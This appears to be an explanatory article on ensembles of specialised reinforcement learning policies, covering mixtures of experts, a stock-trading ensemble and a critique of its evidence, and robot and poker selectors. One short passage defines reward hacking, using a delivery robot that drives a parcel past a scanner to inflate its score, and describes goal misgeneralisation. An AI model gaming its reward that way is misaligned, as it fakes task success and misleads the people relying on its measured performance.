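# Ensembles of specialised policies in reinforcement learning and their reliability

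## What an ensemble of specialised policies is, and what reliability means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to earn higher scores. Usually a single agent handles the whole task. In an ensemble of specialised policies, several agents train separately, each for one action, one kind of situation or one part of the score, and a rule turns their outputs into one decision. *Action-specialized expert ensemble trading system with extended discrete action space* (Leem and Kim, 2020) describes an ensemble of this kind that trades stock indices, with separate agents for buying, holding and selling.

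Each specialised policy may have less to learn than a single general policy, and using several may be safer than relying on one, but neither advantage is guaranteed. Whether such an agent counts as reliable depends a good deal on what "reliable" means.

### A robot at a junction

A robot carrying parcels through a hospital reaches a junction. The left corridor is short but has a blind corner, and the right corridor is long and empty. The state is the information the robot has at this moment (position, battery level, sensor readings). Its possible actions are to go left, go right or wait. The reward is the score the designers assign to each step. In this example, it is 10 for a delivery, −10 for a collision, which ends the trip, and 0 for everything else. A policy is the rule by which the robot chooses an action in each state. In current systems it is usually a neural network, and it may give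 probabilities for the actions instead of a single choice.

Rewards that come later count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, so a delivery on the third move is worth 10 × 0.9² = 8.1 at the junction and a delivery on the sixth move about 5.9. The action value, or Q-value, of an action is the discounted sum of future rewards that the robot can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. Song, Suganthan and colleagues (2023), in *Ensemble Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, give the standard formula, which written out is

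Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where s is the present state, a the action, γ the discount factor, r₀, r₁ and so on the successive rewards, and E the average over everything that chance may bring.

Suppose that on one trip in ten a trolley stands behind the blind corner, and the robot hits it on its second move. Going left is then worth 0.9 × 8.1 − 0.1 × 9 = 6.39 and going right is worth 5.9, so left is better. If the trolley is there on one trip in five, going left is worth only 4.68, and right is better. The two choices are worth the same when the trolley is there on about 13% of trips.

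The robot has to estimate action values from its own trips because it isn't given these probabilities. If one robot happens to meet the trolley more often than another, the two may learn opposite habits at the same junction. This variation is a problem in practice. In *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) describe deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, as highly variable in performance and sensitive even to the random seed, the number that determines the chance events in a training run.

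### Three designs that are easy to confuse

The oldest remedy is to train several learners and combine their outputs. In a redundant ensemble, every member learns the whole task and contributes to every decision, and members differ only in random seed, data or settings. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained ten speech recognition networks with the same architecture but different random starting values. Averaging their predictions raised accuracy on short slices of sound from 58.9% to 61.1%. Also giving each network different data made no significant difference.

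Why should averaging near-copies help at all? Song and colleagues give the expected squared error of an average of N predictions as

bias² + variance/N + (1 − 1/N) × covariance.

Bias is the average amount by which the members' estimates miss the truth in the same direction, variance is how much each member's estimates vary around their own average, and covariance is how much the members' errors vary together. Averaging ten members cuts the variance term to a tenth, but it leaves the bias unchanged and keeps nine tenths of the covariance term. If all ten robots underestimate the trolley, so does their average. The formula applies to averages and does not carry over exactly to votes, but in both cases pooling reduces the errors that members make separately and leaves the shared errors in place.

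A specialised ensemble gives its members different jobs. The hospital might train one learner in corridors, one in lifts and one on crowded wards, or one learner on a reward for speed and another on a penalty for collisions. Such ensembles differ in what the specialists have in common and in how a decision is made. Leem and Kim's traders all used the same price data and type of network, but had different reward values so that each leaned towards its own action. All of the traders then voted. Loussouarn, Nayak and Leung (2026), in *Single or Multiple Policies for Phase-Structured Reinforcement Learning?*, studied tasks that run through known phases, where the current phase determines which single specialist acts. For image recognition, Hinton and colleagues trained one generalist network on everything and used it to choose which specialists to consult.

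A mixture of experts learns how to divide the work. One network contains several sub-networks, called experts, and a gate (many papers call it a router) that reads the input and sets each expert's weight. *Peirce in the Machine* (Rushing, 2024) names two differences from an ordinary ensemble. The experts and the gate train together, whereas ensemble members train separately and are combined afterwards. The gate's weights also depend on the input, whereas an ordinary average or vote uses the same weights every time. A specialised ensemble can use either kind of weighting, which is partly why people confuse it with a mixture of experts. *CROSS* (2026), a system for controlling traffic signals, is a clear case of a mixture because its experts start untrained and learn alongside the router, without being told which traffic each should handle.

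A component called an "expert" is not necessarily a policy, and it may not specialise in a recognisable subject. Obando-Ceron, Sokar and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtures of Experts Unlock Parameter Scaling for Deep RL*, put experts into the second-to-last layer of game-playing networks. These experts are not policies, because they transform internal features and do not propose actions. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, compared which experts three language models relied on for nine fields, from mathematics to law. The leading experts were largely the same across fields, with an average overlap of about 0.87 on a scale where 1 means that two fields use exactly the same ones. *RouterInterp* (2026) argues that experts may still specialise, but in small, scattered topics that do not form a domain a human would recognise.

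Some systems fall between a specialised ensemble and a mixture of experts. *Map-Distribution Mixture-of-Experts for Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2026) trains its pathfinding policies, freezes them, and then trains a router to weight their outputs. An optional last step trains everything jointly, which turns the system from a specialised ensemble with a learned gate into a mixture of experts. A mixture of experts can also contain an ensemble. In *Do Mixture-of-Experts Routers Benefit from Ensembling?*, Veselý and Jitaru (2026) put a redundant ensemble of routers inside one for image and tabular data, and found a mild benefit.

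### What the builder has to settle

Before deciding how to divide a task among specialists, a designer has to decide whether to divide it at all. Loussouarn and colleagues prove that a single policy that knows the current phase can represent anything a set of phase specialists can. For example, a robot with one network and a signal that it is in the lift phase could in principle behave exactly like the lift specialist. So if specialists do better, it is because each has a simpler task to learn during training.

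Dividing a fixed budget of experience among M specialists leaves each with roughly 1/M of the data. Loussouarn and colleagues isolated the effect of this using a simulated pendulum and ten phases that were in fact identical. Each specialist received about 500,000 of the five million steps, and the single policy beat them by a wide margin. When the phases demanded sufficiently different behaviour, the specialists did better than the single policy. Ensembles can also have problems when one specialist hands over to another. Training doesn't reward a corridor specialist for leaving the robot well placed for the lift unless it includes what happens next.

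Members can also share experience or parts of their networks, but pooling experience can make individual members worse. In *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) trained redundant ensembles of ten members. Each member learned from the whole ensemble's trials, so only a tenth of its data came from its own behaviour. In most of 55 Atari games, and in three of four simulated robot tasks, the individual members did worse than an agent trained alone on the same amount of data. Voting or averaging often, but not always, made up the loss. In the four games where Lin and colleagues tried it, sharing early network layers helped the individual members but also made them more alike, and voting then added less.

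Training each policy separately avoids this but multiplies the amount of training. In *SEERL*, Saphal, Ravindran and colleagues (2021) avoid much of that extra training by saving several policies from one run. They raise the learning rate sharply at intervals, which moves the network out of its current solution and lets it settle into another. Pooling policies is worthwhile because they differ, but they also found that very diverse sets made poor ensembles. *Rethinking Policy Diversity in Ensemble Policy Gradient in Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from theory, that too much difference between agents training together across many parallel simulations harms stability and wastes data.

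An aggregation rule combines the members' outputs into one action by voting, averaging or selecting one member. Saphal and colleagues warn that selecting the member with the highest action value is unsound when members trained independently, because their estimates settle at different levels. If one member gives left a value of 8 and another gives right a value of 6, the difference may reflect different scales rather than a real preference. The problem is worse for specialists with different rewards, because their values measure different things.

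Last, somebody must decide what the system does when members disagree. By default it carries on, because the aggregation rule still produces an action. It could instead slow down, stop, hand over to a simpler controller or call a person. Disagreement is a more useful warning in some designs than in others. Members of a redundant ensemble all learned the same task, so disagreement among them is some evidence that the situation is hard or new. But the corridor specialist and the lift specialist may disagree inside a lift simply because the corridor specialist has never been in one. An alarm triggered by that kind of disagreement would often go off when nothing was wrong.

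### Three meanings of reliability

Researchers most often use "reliability" to mean good results across training runs. If the robot is trained twenty times from twenty seeds, a reliable algorithm produces twenty robots that deliver parcels well, rather than three that excel and five that fail. Chan and colleagues measure the spread between runs (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles) and, separately, the average of the worst runs, known as conditional value at risk. With twenty robots and a 10% cut-off, that is the average of the worst two. They compared algorithms on simulated robots and on 60 Atari games, and the algorithm with the best median score was not always the most reliable. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) notes that when runs resemble each other, developers also need fewer of them to find a good agent.

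A hospital buys one finished robot, though, and cares more that it has few severe failures in unfamiliar situations, which averages hide. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents based on language models, kept safety out of its overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would otherwise look fine. The paper also measured how performance changes when instructions are reworded or tools break. Its "consistency" refers to repeated runs of one finished model on the same task, not to agreement between separately trained models.

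That leaves the question of whether people, or a monitor, can notice failures in time. Rabanser and colleagues split this into calibration and discrimination. Confidence is calibrated if tasks done with 80% confidence succeed 80% of the time, and it discriminates if it is higher on successes than on failures. A robot that reports 80% confidence on every trip and delivers four parcels in five is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which trip to watch. In Rabanser and colleagues' tests, calibration improved noticeably in recent models, while discrimination on GAIA, a test of general assistants, did not. A warning must also come early enough to act on, which for a robot means while it still has room to brake. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends measuring the whole course of a task and not just its result.

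An agent can have any of these without the others. All twenty robots might deliver 97% of parcels in the building where they trained, then drive down the stairs the first time someone props open the fire door. Their training was repeatable, but the failure is severe. Another twenty might range from excellent to hopeless but all halt when their sensors show something odd, so nobody gets hurt despite the poor training. A third fleet might also fall down the stairs, but its confidence might collapse ten metres before the edge, early enough for a porter or an automatic brake to stop it. A robot that almost never fails may give no warning when it does.

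### How a well-trained policy goes wrong

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent meets in use and those it met in training. The robot might learn at night, when a trolley is behind the corner on one trip in ten, and then work by day, when there is one on one trip in five. Turning left would then be a mistake, although the robot itself hasn't changed. Specialists can be badly affected by this shift. In *Robust Exploration in Directed Controller Synthesis via Reinforcement Learning with Soft Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), a study of automatic controller design, each expert succeeded only in a narrow band around the problem settings it had trained on.

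Reward hacking means gaining a high measured reward by exploiting faults in the measure, without doing the intended task. Suppose the hospital counts a delivery whenever the scanner at the ward desk reads a parcel. A robot could then score highly by driving the same parcel back and forth past the scanner, without delivering anything to patients.

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes it from loss of ability, where an agent in an unfamiliar setting can't act competently, and demonstrates it in a video game whose agent ran skilfully past the coin it was supposed to collect. The paper considers it potentially the more dangerous failure, because the agent uses its skill to pursue the wrong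 goal. In the hospital, this could happen if every delivery desk in the training building stood at the far end of a corridor. The reward would be correct, but "go to the desk" and "go to the far end" would earn the same reward. If the desks are then moved, ten robots trained in that building may well vote unanimously to go to the far end.

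## Training one policy for each action

The simplest way to divide a task is by action. At the hospital junction, one learner would handle going left, one going right and one waiting. The idea dates from the early 1990s, but the early version gave each action its own value estimate rather than its own policy.

### A separate network for each action value

In *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, Lin (1992) trained agents to survive in a simulated world of food, obstacles and moving enemies. Some of them used Q-learning, which learns action values by trial and error. After each move, the agent forms a target by adding the reward it received to the discounted value of the best action available next. It then shifts its estimate of the chosen action's value towards that target. The agent learns nothing from the move about the actions it didn't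 take, so their estimates should stay the same.

A single network with one output per action generally can't adjust one action's value without changing the others, because the outputs share internal units. If the robot turns left and hits a trolley, the network lowers the value of turning left but may also lower the value of waiting. Lin avoided this by giving each action its own network with a single output. Lin built every agent this way, so the experiments don't show how much the separation helped. Lecture notes by Riddle (1999) nevertheless described using a separate network for each action as more successful than simply replacing the table of action values with one network.

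Lin's networks all learned from the same reward, and each one's target depended on the highest estimate from the whole set. Their values were therefore on one scale, so the agent could sensibly pick the action with the highest value. The networks were not separate policies, and none of them could have acted alone.

Most later systems went back to a single network. The deep Q-network, or DQN, takes in the state and outputs a value for every action at once. *NFQ2.0* (2025) compares this with an older design that takes the action as an input and runs once for each action. Neither design was clearly better across three training runs of each on a standard task, balancing a pole on a moving cart.

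Sharing between actions can also be an advantage. Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions*, point out that the actions in a state often have similar values. If the robot's battery is nearly flat, for example, then left, right and wait are all worth little, and it is wasteful to learn this three times. Their method adds a final step to the network. The network first produces a number z for each action, and the step then adds the same amount to all of them:

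Q(s, a) = z(a) + k × (average of z over all actions),

where k is a constant that the designer sets. With two actions, k = 2 and z values of 3 and 1, the average is 2 and the action values are 7 and 5. A correction to one action changes the average, so it moves the other action too. This improved overall results across 57 Atari games and greatly reduced the network's tendency to overestimate values.

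The interference Lin described and the sharing Nagarajan and colleagues described are much the same effect. It helps when the actions in a state are good or bad together, and hurts when they aren't. The Atari experiments used ordinary DQNs for comparison, which already share internal units between actions, so they are not a direct test against separate networks.

Bester, James and Konidaris (2019), in *Multi-Pass Q-Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning with Parameterised Action Spaces*, found a case where sharing a network between actions did harm. In one of their games, the agent chooses whether to run, hop or leap, and how far. An earlier algorithm fed all three distances into one network, so changing the leap distance also changed the estimated values of running and hopping. Early in training, this could make the agent choose a fatal leap when it should have run. Separate networks would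 solve the problem, but Bester and colleagues note that this would duplicate parameters and stop the actions from sharing useful features. They instead ran the same network once per action, with the other actions' distances set to zero. This method beat the earlier algorithm in that game and in two simulated football tasks.

### Leem and Kim's three traders

Leem and Kim divided the task more completely, because each of their specialists is itself a policy. Each is a DQN that takes the last 200 closing prices of a stock index and assigns a value to each of three actions: sell (−1), hold (0) and buy (+1). Selling earns money when the price falls. The three specialists differ only in their reward.

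The basic reward is

r = (1 + a × (pₜ − pₜ₋₁)/pₜ₋₁) × pₜ₋₁/pₜ₋₁₀₀,

where a is the action and pₜ is the closing price on day t. The first factor is 1 plus the day's profit or loss. The second is the price change over roughly the previous hundred days, and it is the same whichever action the agent takes.

Each specialist gets a multiple of this reward when it chooses its own action and the price moves accordingly. The multiplier depends on the size of the move:

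| Size of the day's price move | Buy specialist, when it buys and the price rises | Sell specialist, when it sells and the price falls | Hold specialist, when it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3% | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| 0.3% to 1% | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 1% to 2% | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 2% to 3% | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| 3% to 5% | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| Over 5% | 10 | 10 | 1 |

Leem and Kim chose 0.3% as the threshold because many studies assume that a trade costs about that much, in which case smaller moves aren't worth trading on. The multipliers apply only to correct decisions, so a buy specialist that buys before a fall gets the ordinary reward, with no extra penalty.

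The specialists were trained on prices from 1987 to 2006 and tested on prices from 2007 to 2017, separately for the S&P 500 in the United States, the Hang Seng in Hong Kong and the Eurostoxx 50 in the euro area. During the test period, the networks kept learning from each batch of days after trading on it. Soft voting combined the three specialists' outputs by converting each one's action values into shares that add up to 1, then averaging the shares. Training all three took about 3.5 times as long as training one ordinary network.

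Leem and Kim also let the agent buy or sell up to five or ten shares at a time, which gave it 11 or 21 actions. In a separate variation, they replaced profit with the Sortino ratio as the basic reward. This ratio divides the average return by the variability of the losses, so it favours steady gains.

### What the profit reward would teach

The multipliers have a side effect that Leem and Kim do not discuss. The calculation below, which is not theirs, uses their profit formula as printed and, for simplicity, sets the hundred-day factor to 1.

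If the price rises by 0.8%, the ordinary reward is 1.008 for buying, 1 for holding and 0.992 for selling. All three are close to 1 because the formula starts from 1 and daily profits are small. The buy specialist's multiplier raises the 1.008 to about 3.02. If the price falls by 0.8% instead, buying earns 0.992. A correct purchase therefore earns about 2 more than the other actions, while a wrong one falls short of them by less than 0.02.

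Now suppose that a third of days bring a rise of more than 0.3%, a third bring a fall of more than 0.3% and the rest fall in between. Leem and Kim describe their training data as roughly balanced in this way. If the specialist can't predict which kind of day is coming, its expected reward for buying is about

⅓ × 3 + ⅔ × 1 ≈ 1.67,

compared with about 1 for holding or selling. It should therefore buy every day. The larger multipliers for larger rises only strengthen this preference. By the same reasoning, the sell specialist should sell every day. The hold specialist expects ⅓ × 7 + ⅔ × 1 = 3.0 from holding, so it should always hold. Future rewards don't alter any of this, because the simulated trades have no effect on prices and the future is worth the same whatever the agent does today.

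Even a good forecast would rarely change the buy specialist's decision. If the price is about to rise or fall by 0.8%, buying has the highest expected reward unless the chance of a rise is below about 0.8%. The main cause is the 1 at the start of the formula. If the reward were only the day's profit or loss, with the same multiplier, the specialist would buy when the chance of a rise was above one third. It would still favour buying, but a forecast could change its decision.

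These habits would also determine the result of the vote. With the expected rewards above, soft voting would give 49% of the buy specialist's vote to buying, 49% of the sell specialist's to selling and 79% of the hold specialist's to holding. Averaged across the three specialists, holding would get 43% of the vote, and buying and selling 28% each. An ensemble with no ability to predict prices would therefore hold every day, because the multiplier is 7 for holding and only 3 for buying and selling.

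The published returns show that the trained specialists must have varied their actions, and that they made money by doing so. Leem and Kim count profit from a starting stake of 1, so a trader that always held would finish with exactly 1. Their best hold specialist on the S&P 500 finished with 3.71. The Eurostoxx 50 fell by 16.3% over the test period, so always buying would have left about 0.84, but the best buy specialist finished with 3.47. The printed formula doesn't explain how the specialists did this. Errors in the networks' estimates could have made them switch between actions, but random switching would be unlikely to earn such returns. The program may also have differed from the formula.

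### Better together than alone

The specialised ensembles finished with 39.1% more than single networks on average, and 21.6% more than ordinary ensembles of three networks trained on the unmodified reward. The simplest version, with three actions and the profit reward, gave these final values for a stake of 1:

| Index | Buying once and keeping | Single network | Ordinary ensemble | Specialised ensemble |
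|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 1.89 | 3.52 | 3.95 | 4.25 |
| Hang Seng | 1.47 | 3.22 | 3.72 | 4.59 |
| Eurostoxx 50 | 0.84 | 3.38 | 3.69 | 4.27 |

The eighteen comparisons covered three indices, three sets of actions and two kinds of reward. The specialised ensemble had the higher average in all of them. Its lead over the ordinary ensemble was above 60% in two comparisons, both with 11 actions and the profit reward, and about 16% on average in the other sixteen. Those two raised the overall average lead to 21.6%.

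The specialists performed less well individually. Leem and Kim list the best two specialists of each kind next to the best two single networks, and the top specialist beat the top single network in only 22 of 54 cases. With three actions and the profit reward, all three kinds of specialist beat the single network on the Hang Seng but lost to it on the S&P 500.

So the advantage came from combining the specialists. One possible reason is that specialists with different rewards make different mistakes, which averaging can cancel. Another, unrelated to specialisation, is that the multipliers make the differences in value between actions much larger and so easier to learn. Under the ordinary profit reward, every action is worth about 6.7, and buying and selling typically differ by a few hundredths at most, which is hard for a network to learn. A single network trained with all three sets of multipliers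 would help separate these explanations, but Leem and Kim did not include one.

The larger sets of actions raised profits further, but mainly by allowing larger trades. Leem and Kim report increases of 427% with 11 actions and 857% with 21, but their worked example shows that these figures are ratios of the new profit to the original. The agents therefore earned about 4.3 and 8.6 times the original profit while trading up to five and ten times as many shares. The extended versions did about 29% better than a three-action agent that always traded the larger number of shares.

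### Weaknesses in the evidence

The figures above describe selected models. Leem and Kim trained ten single networks and reported the best five. For the ordinary ensembles, they formed the ten possible trios from those five networks and again kept the best five. For the specialised ensembles, they took the best two specialists of each kind, formed the eight possible combinations and kept the best five. Researchers average several runs to show what a method usually achieves, but an average that leaves out the weaker results doesn't show this.

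Leem and Kim appear to have chosen their five models with hindsight. They describe a training period and a test period but no separate validation period, and their published rankings are based on profits in the test period. An investor in January 2007 could not have known which five would do best over the next eleven years. *The Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Quantitative Finance* (2024), a survey, describes another trading ensemble with a sounder procedure, which compared three agents on a validation period and let the best one trade in the following quarter.

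Hindsight raises the figures for all three methods, so it doesn't necessarily explain the difference between them. The specialised ensembles did have one advantage, since their members came from the best two networks of each kind, while the ordinary ensembles drew on the best five. This advantage looks small, because the best two single networks with three actions and the profit reward finished only 1% to 3% above the average of the best five. The specialised ensembles led the ordinary ones by 7% to 23%.

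Trading costs could matter more. The 0.3% cost determines where the multipliers begin, but it does not appear in the profit formula, so the simulated trades seem to have been free. On the S&P 500, the specialised ensemble's lead over the ordinary one was about 0.30 of the original stake. If each trade cost 0.3% of the stake, about 100 extra trades in eleven years would cancel that lead. On the Hang Seng, it would take about 290. Without a count of each ensemble's trades, readers cannot tell whether the specialised ensemble would still lead after costs.

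Leem and Kim's significance tests don't settle the question either. For the three-action ensembles on the S&P 500, they report a t value of 11.42 and a probability of about 10⁻²⁹ that chance alone would produce such a difference. With five results on each side, that t value would give a probability of about 3 in a million. A probability as small as 10⁻²⁹ would require thousands of data points, so the test may have treated each trading day as a separate result. Thousands of days from a few trained models provide little evidence about how another trained model would perform.

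No independent replication appears to have been published. The 2024 survey summarises the method without retesting it, and describes ensembles as conspicuously underrepresented in research on trading. EconPapers, an index of economics research, listed two citations of Leem and Kim in July 2025. The result is promising but comes from a single team, and it needs a replication that includes trading costs and selects its models before the test begins.

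### Recent relatives

Complete policies for individual actions are hard to find in research from 2025 and 2026. Most related work keeps one network and divides only its outputs. *Selective Growing Q-Networks (SGQN)* (2026) traces this approach to action branching, a 2018 method for decisions with several parts, such as setting every joint of a robot arm at once. Each part of the decision gets its own group of outputs, called a head, and all the heads share the earlier layers.

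*Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* (2026) uses this design for traffic lights. Each local head chooses among 49 options, and one global head chooses among 41. With two local heads, the network needs 49 + 49 + 41 = 139 outputs, whereas listing every combination would take 98,441. Each head chooses one part of the decision and the system carries out all the parts together, whereas Leem and Kim's traders compete.

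A closer comparison in finance divides the work by episode instead of by action. Ardaiz, Budati and Habibnia (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts for Cryptocurrency Order Execution*, trained agents to sell a large holding of bitcoin within about 50 minutes at the best price they could get. They compared a single network with sets of two, four and eight separately trained specialists, and kept all 100 training runs of each design. The specialists did not significantly reduce average cost. With eight specialists, the estimated saving was 0.03 basis points (hundredths of a percent), with a 95% confidence interval from a saving of 0.15 to a loss of 0.09. Selling everything at once cost less than using any of the trained agents, although the simulation favoured early sales.

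In 11 of the 100 single-network runs, the agent sold nothing in any of the 500 test episodes until the simulation forced it to. This never happened in the runs with four or eight specialists, but specialists were not needed to prevent it. When Ardaiz and colleagues gradually reduced the single network's random exploration during training, such failures fell from 12 in 100 runs to none. The statistical conclusion about the specialists' apparent benefit also changed between 30 runs and 100, which suggests that five selected runs can establish little. In the worst 5% of episodes, the eight-specialist agents' costs averaged 11.5 basis points more than the single network's.

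## Training specialists for different situations

A designer can assign each specialist a kind of situation, rather than a single action, and let it use every action there. The designer first divides the situations by task, phase, opponent or environment setting, and trains a policy on each part. The designer can then either keep all the policies and add a selector to choose which one acts, or train a single new policy to imitate them all.

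The hospital robot's work divides into corridors, lifts and wards, but many tasks have no such obvious boundaries. Cryptocurrency prices, for example, don't come labelled as rising or falling. In *EarnHFT*, Qin, Sun and colleagues (2024) cut the price history into chunks and trained some trading agents mostly on falling prices and others mostly on rising ones. Every agent could still train on every kind of chunk, which kept it from becoming useless outside the market it trained on most. They then ran the 200 agents on a separate nine-day validation period, sorted that period into five market trends, and kept the most profitable agents for each trend. Finally, they used Q-learning to train a selector that chooses one of these agents every minute.

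In a further nine days of simulated trading, this system made more profit than six other methods on all four price series, and more than any single agent in its own pool. However, its largest fall from a peak on the currency ether was 13.9%, against 7.0% for the safest alternative. Qin and colleagues attribute this to training signals that reflected profit but not risk. The selector also learned from profit alone, so its training gave it no incentive to correct this.

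### A general policy that calls in specialists

A selector can also use one general policy for most of a task and switch to specialists only for the difficult phases. Zhu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Generalists Act, Specialists Intervene*, did this with a robot arm that had to pick up a connector and push it into a port with 1 mm of clearance. Their general policy is a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. They trained it on 48 human demonstrations and then froze it. They used reinforcement learning to train two specialists, one for pickup and one for insertion, while a human operator corrected attempts that stalled.

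A separate network, the phase selector, triggers every hand-over. It reads a compressed summary of the general policy's internal state, keeps a memory of earlier summaries, and selects the controller that should act. Zhu and colleagues trained it on recordings with labelled phases, so it learned to recognise phases rather than to predict which controller would succeed. On the real robot it runs every five control steps. A specialist takes over from the general policy as soon as the selector picks it. To prevent rapid switching, the specialist gives up control only after the selector has picked another controller three times in a row, or once if the specialist has been in control for 30 steps.

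The general policy plans a short sequence of movements at a time, and the specialist receives this proposal as one of its inputs. Leaving aside an optional term for smoothness, the specialist's training minimises

−λ₁ × Q(s, a) + λ₂ × (average squared difference between a and the proposal),

where a is the specialist's own sequence of movements, Q is its estimated value, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance. In the simulated experiments, λ₂ fell from 7 to 2.5 during training while λ₁ rose from 0.05 to 0.45. The specialist therefore began close to the general policy and gradually gained freedom to depart from it. The penalty applies only during training. Afterwards the specialist still sees the proposal, but nothing forces it to stay near it.

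The real robot completed 23 of 35 trials within a minute with the specialists, but only 3 with the general policy alone. The difference is too large to be due to chance, but it doesn't show how much specialisation contributed, because the specialists also had practice and human corrections that the frozen general policy never received. A fairer test would give the same extra training to a single policy.

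The gains in simulation were smaller. On LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks, adding a pickup specialist raised successes from 110 to 119 in 130 episodes. Zhu and colleagues chose which saved version of the specialist to use by its success on LIBERO, so this result probably overstates the gain slightly. They also tried the method on four other general policies. These already succeeded in at least 97% of the easier episodes, where they gained at most two successes in 100. In 30 longer episodes, two of the policies lost one success each and the other two did not change.

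### Wrong hand-overs and unfamiliar states

A specialist can cause failures by taking over when the general policy would have succeeded. Zhu and colleagues measured this on LIBERO-Plus, which alters the LIBERO tasks to make them unfamiliar. On its single-object tasks, the general policy alone completed about 1,041 of 2,357 episodes. With the specialist added, 226 of the failed episodes succeeded, but 137 of the successful ones (about 13%) failed. Overall success still rose from 44% to 48%, so the new failures aren't visible in the average. The experiment doesn't separate failures caused by the selector calling the specialist at the wrong moment from those caused by the specialist mishandling an unfamiliar scene.

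A correct hand-over can also come too late. Zhu and colleagues' system discards the outgoing controller's remaining movements as soon as control changes. When they let the controller finish those movements first, successes on LIBERO fell from 119 to 112, and spoiled successes rose from one to four.

There may also be states between two specialists that neither has trained on. Zhu and colleagues rewarded each specialist only for success in its own phase, and its value estimates stopped at the hand-over, so nothing encouraged the pickup specialist to hold the connector in a way that suited insertion. On the real robot, it left the arm and the connector in positions outside the insertion specialist's initial training, which also caused errors in the phase selector. To address this, they trained both specialists and the selector further on continuous runs of the whole task. The result of 23 in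 35 is therefore for specialists that had trained together. In the hospital, adding a new lift specialist might likewise mean further training for the corridor specialist that brings the robot to the lift.

### How many specialists are enough

Controller synthesis is the automatic design of control software that provably meets its requirements. *Robust Exploration in Directed Controller Synthesis via Reinforcement Learning with Soft Mixture-of-Experts* applies it to air traffic, where the software must use altitude levels to keep landing aircraft apart. The policies guide the search for a controller rather than control the aircraft themselves. A search fails if it doesn't find a valid controller within 10,000 steps, so a poor policy leaves the problem unsolved but doesn't produce an unsafe controller.

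The specialists trained on small problems, with two or three aircraft and one to three altitude levels. These six settings, with ten random seeds each, produced 60 policies. The test covered all 225 combinations of up to 15 aircraft and 15 levels. Specialists from different settings succeeded in different regions of this grid, and mixtures of them solved more problems than any single specialist. Most of the gain came from the second and third members. Policies trained with three aircraft and one or two levels usually entered a mixture first, and one trained with three aircraft and three levels then solved many of the remaining problems. Later members mostly solved problems that the mixture could already handle.

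The gate in this system uses a fixed formula and needs no training of its own. At the start of each problem it gives every specialist the score

a − H + M,

where a measures how quickly the specialist solved similar problems in the past, H is the entropy of its first decision (high when it spreads its probability over many actions), and M is the gap between its two most probable actions. The gate converts the scores into weights, keeps them for the whole problem, and averages the specialists' action probabilities accordingly. Running several networks makes each step slower, but the larger mixtures also needed fewer steps, which recovered part of the cost.

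Three specialists may not be enough for other problems. Every problem in this benchmark can be described by two numbers, whereas a hospital robot's situations differ in far more ways. The study also didn't compare its mixtures with mixtures of the same size whose members all trained on the same setting. Identically trained policies can succeed in different situations, so part of the gain may come from redundancy rather than specialisation.

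### Learning which specialist to choose

Zhu and colleagues' selector needed a person to label the phases, but a selector that learns from rewards can find its own divisions. In *Team of Rivals*, Shapira, Rom and colleagues (2026) built such a selector for Havoc, a system that plays six-player poker. Havoc's eight specialists learned by imitation rather than reinforcement learning. Shapira and colleagues trained one network on the games of many human experts, then adjusted its last layer separately for each of eight players. The resulting copies were 80% to 87% accurate at predicting whether their player would fold, call or raise.

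The selector picks a specialist for every move. Its inputs are the betting so far, the size of the pot, the number of active players and an estimated chance of winning, but not the identities of the opponents. Its reward is the money won or lost by the end of the hand.

In 4,000 games, Havoc won an average of 0.013 per game in the paper's units. A copy of Pluribus, an earlier program that had beaten expert humans, lost 0.007. Shapira and colleagues had made this copy by imitation too, so it was probably weaker than the original. A more telling comparison is with Havoc's best specialist, which won 0.012 playing independently in the same games. Shapira and colleagues report that the difference is statistically significant, but it is a small gain from adding a selector and seven other players. They also retrained Havoc eight times, each time leaving out a different specialist and playing against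 it. Havoc outearned seven of the eight.

Havoc switched specialists often, about four times in hands where it had seven turns. Shapira and colleagues take this as evidence that quick changes of style are valuable. The switching shows that the selector's choices varied from turn to turn, but not that the changes won money. Comparing Havoc with a version that had to keep one specialist for the whole hand would test that. The selector also used its eight specialists unevenly. Against a single remaining opponent, it gave 77% of moves to the same specialist, and one of the eight was never chosen.

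However well a selector learns, it can only choose among the policies it has. Mignacco, Jonckheere and Stoltz (2025), in *Online Matching via Reinforcement Learning*, make this precise for a selector that may favour different specialists in different states. They prove that, after T rounds of learning, its average shortfall from the best possible selector is at most

ε/(1 − γ) + B/((1 − γ)²T).

Here γ is the discount factor and ε is an upper bound on the systematic error in the selector's estimates of how good each specialist is. B grows roughly with the square root of T, so the second term shrinks towards zero as learning continues, leaving the first term, which is ten times ε when γ is 0.9.

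The selector's guarantee is relative to the best way of choosing among the given specialists, which may perform much worse than the best policy for the task. If every corridor specialist takes the blind corner at full speed, no selector can make the robot slow down there.

### Merging specialists by distillation

Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. It can merge several specialists into one policy by using each specialist as the teacher for its own situation. The merged policy needs no selector or hand-overs, but it also has no separate members whose disagreement could serve as a warning. A developer could still distil several copies and compare those.

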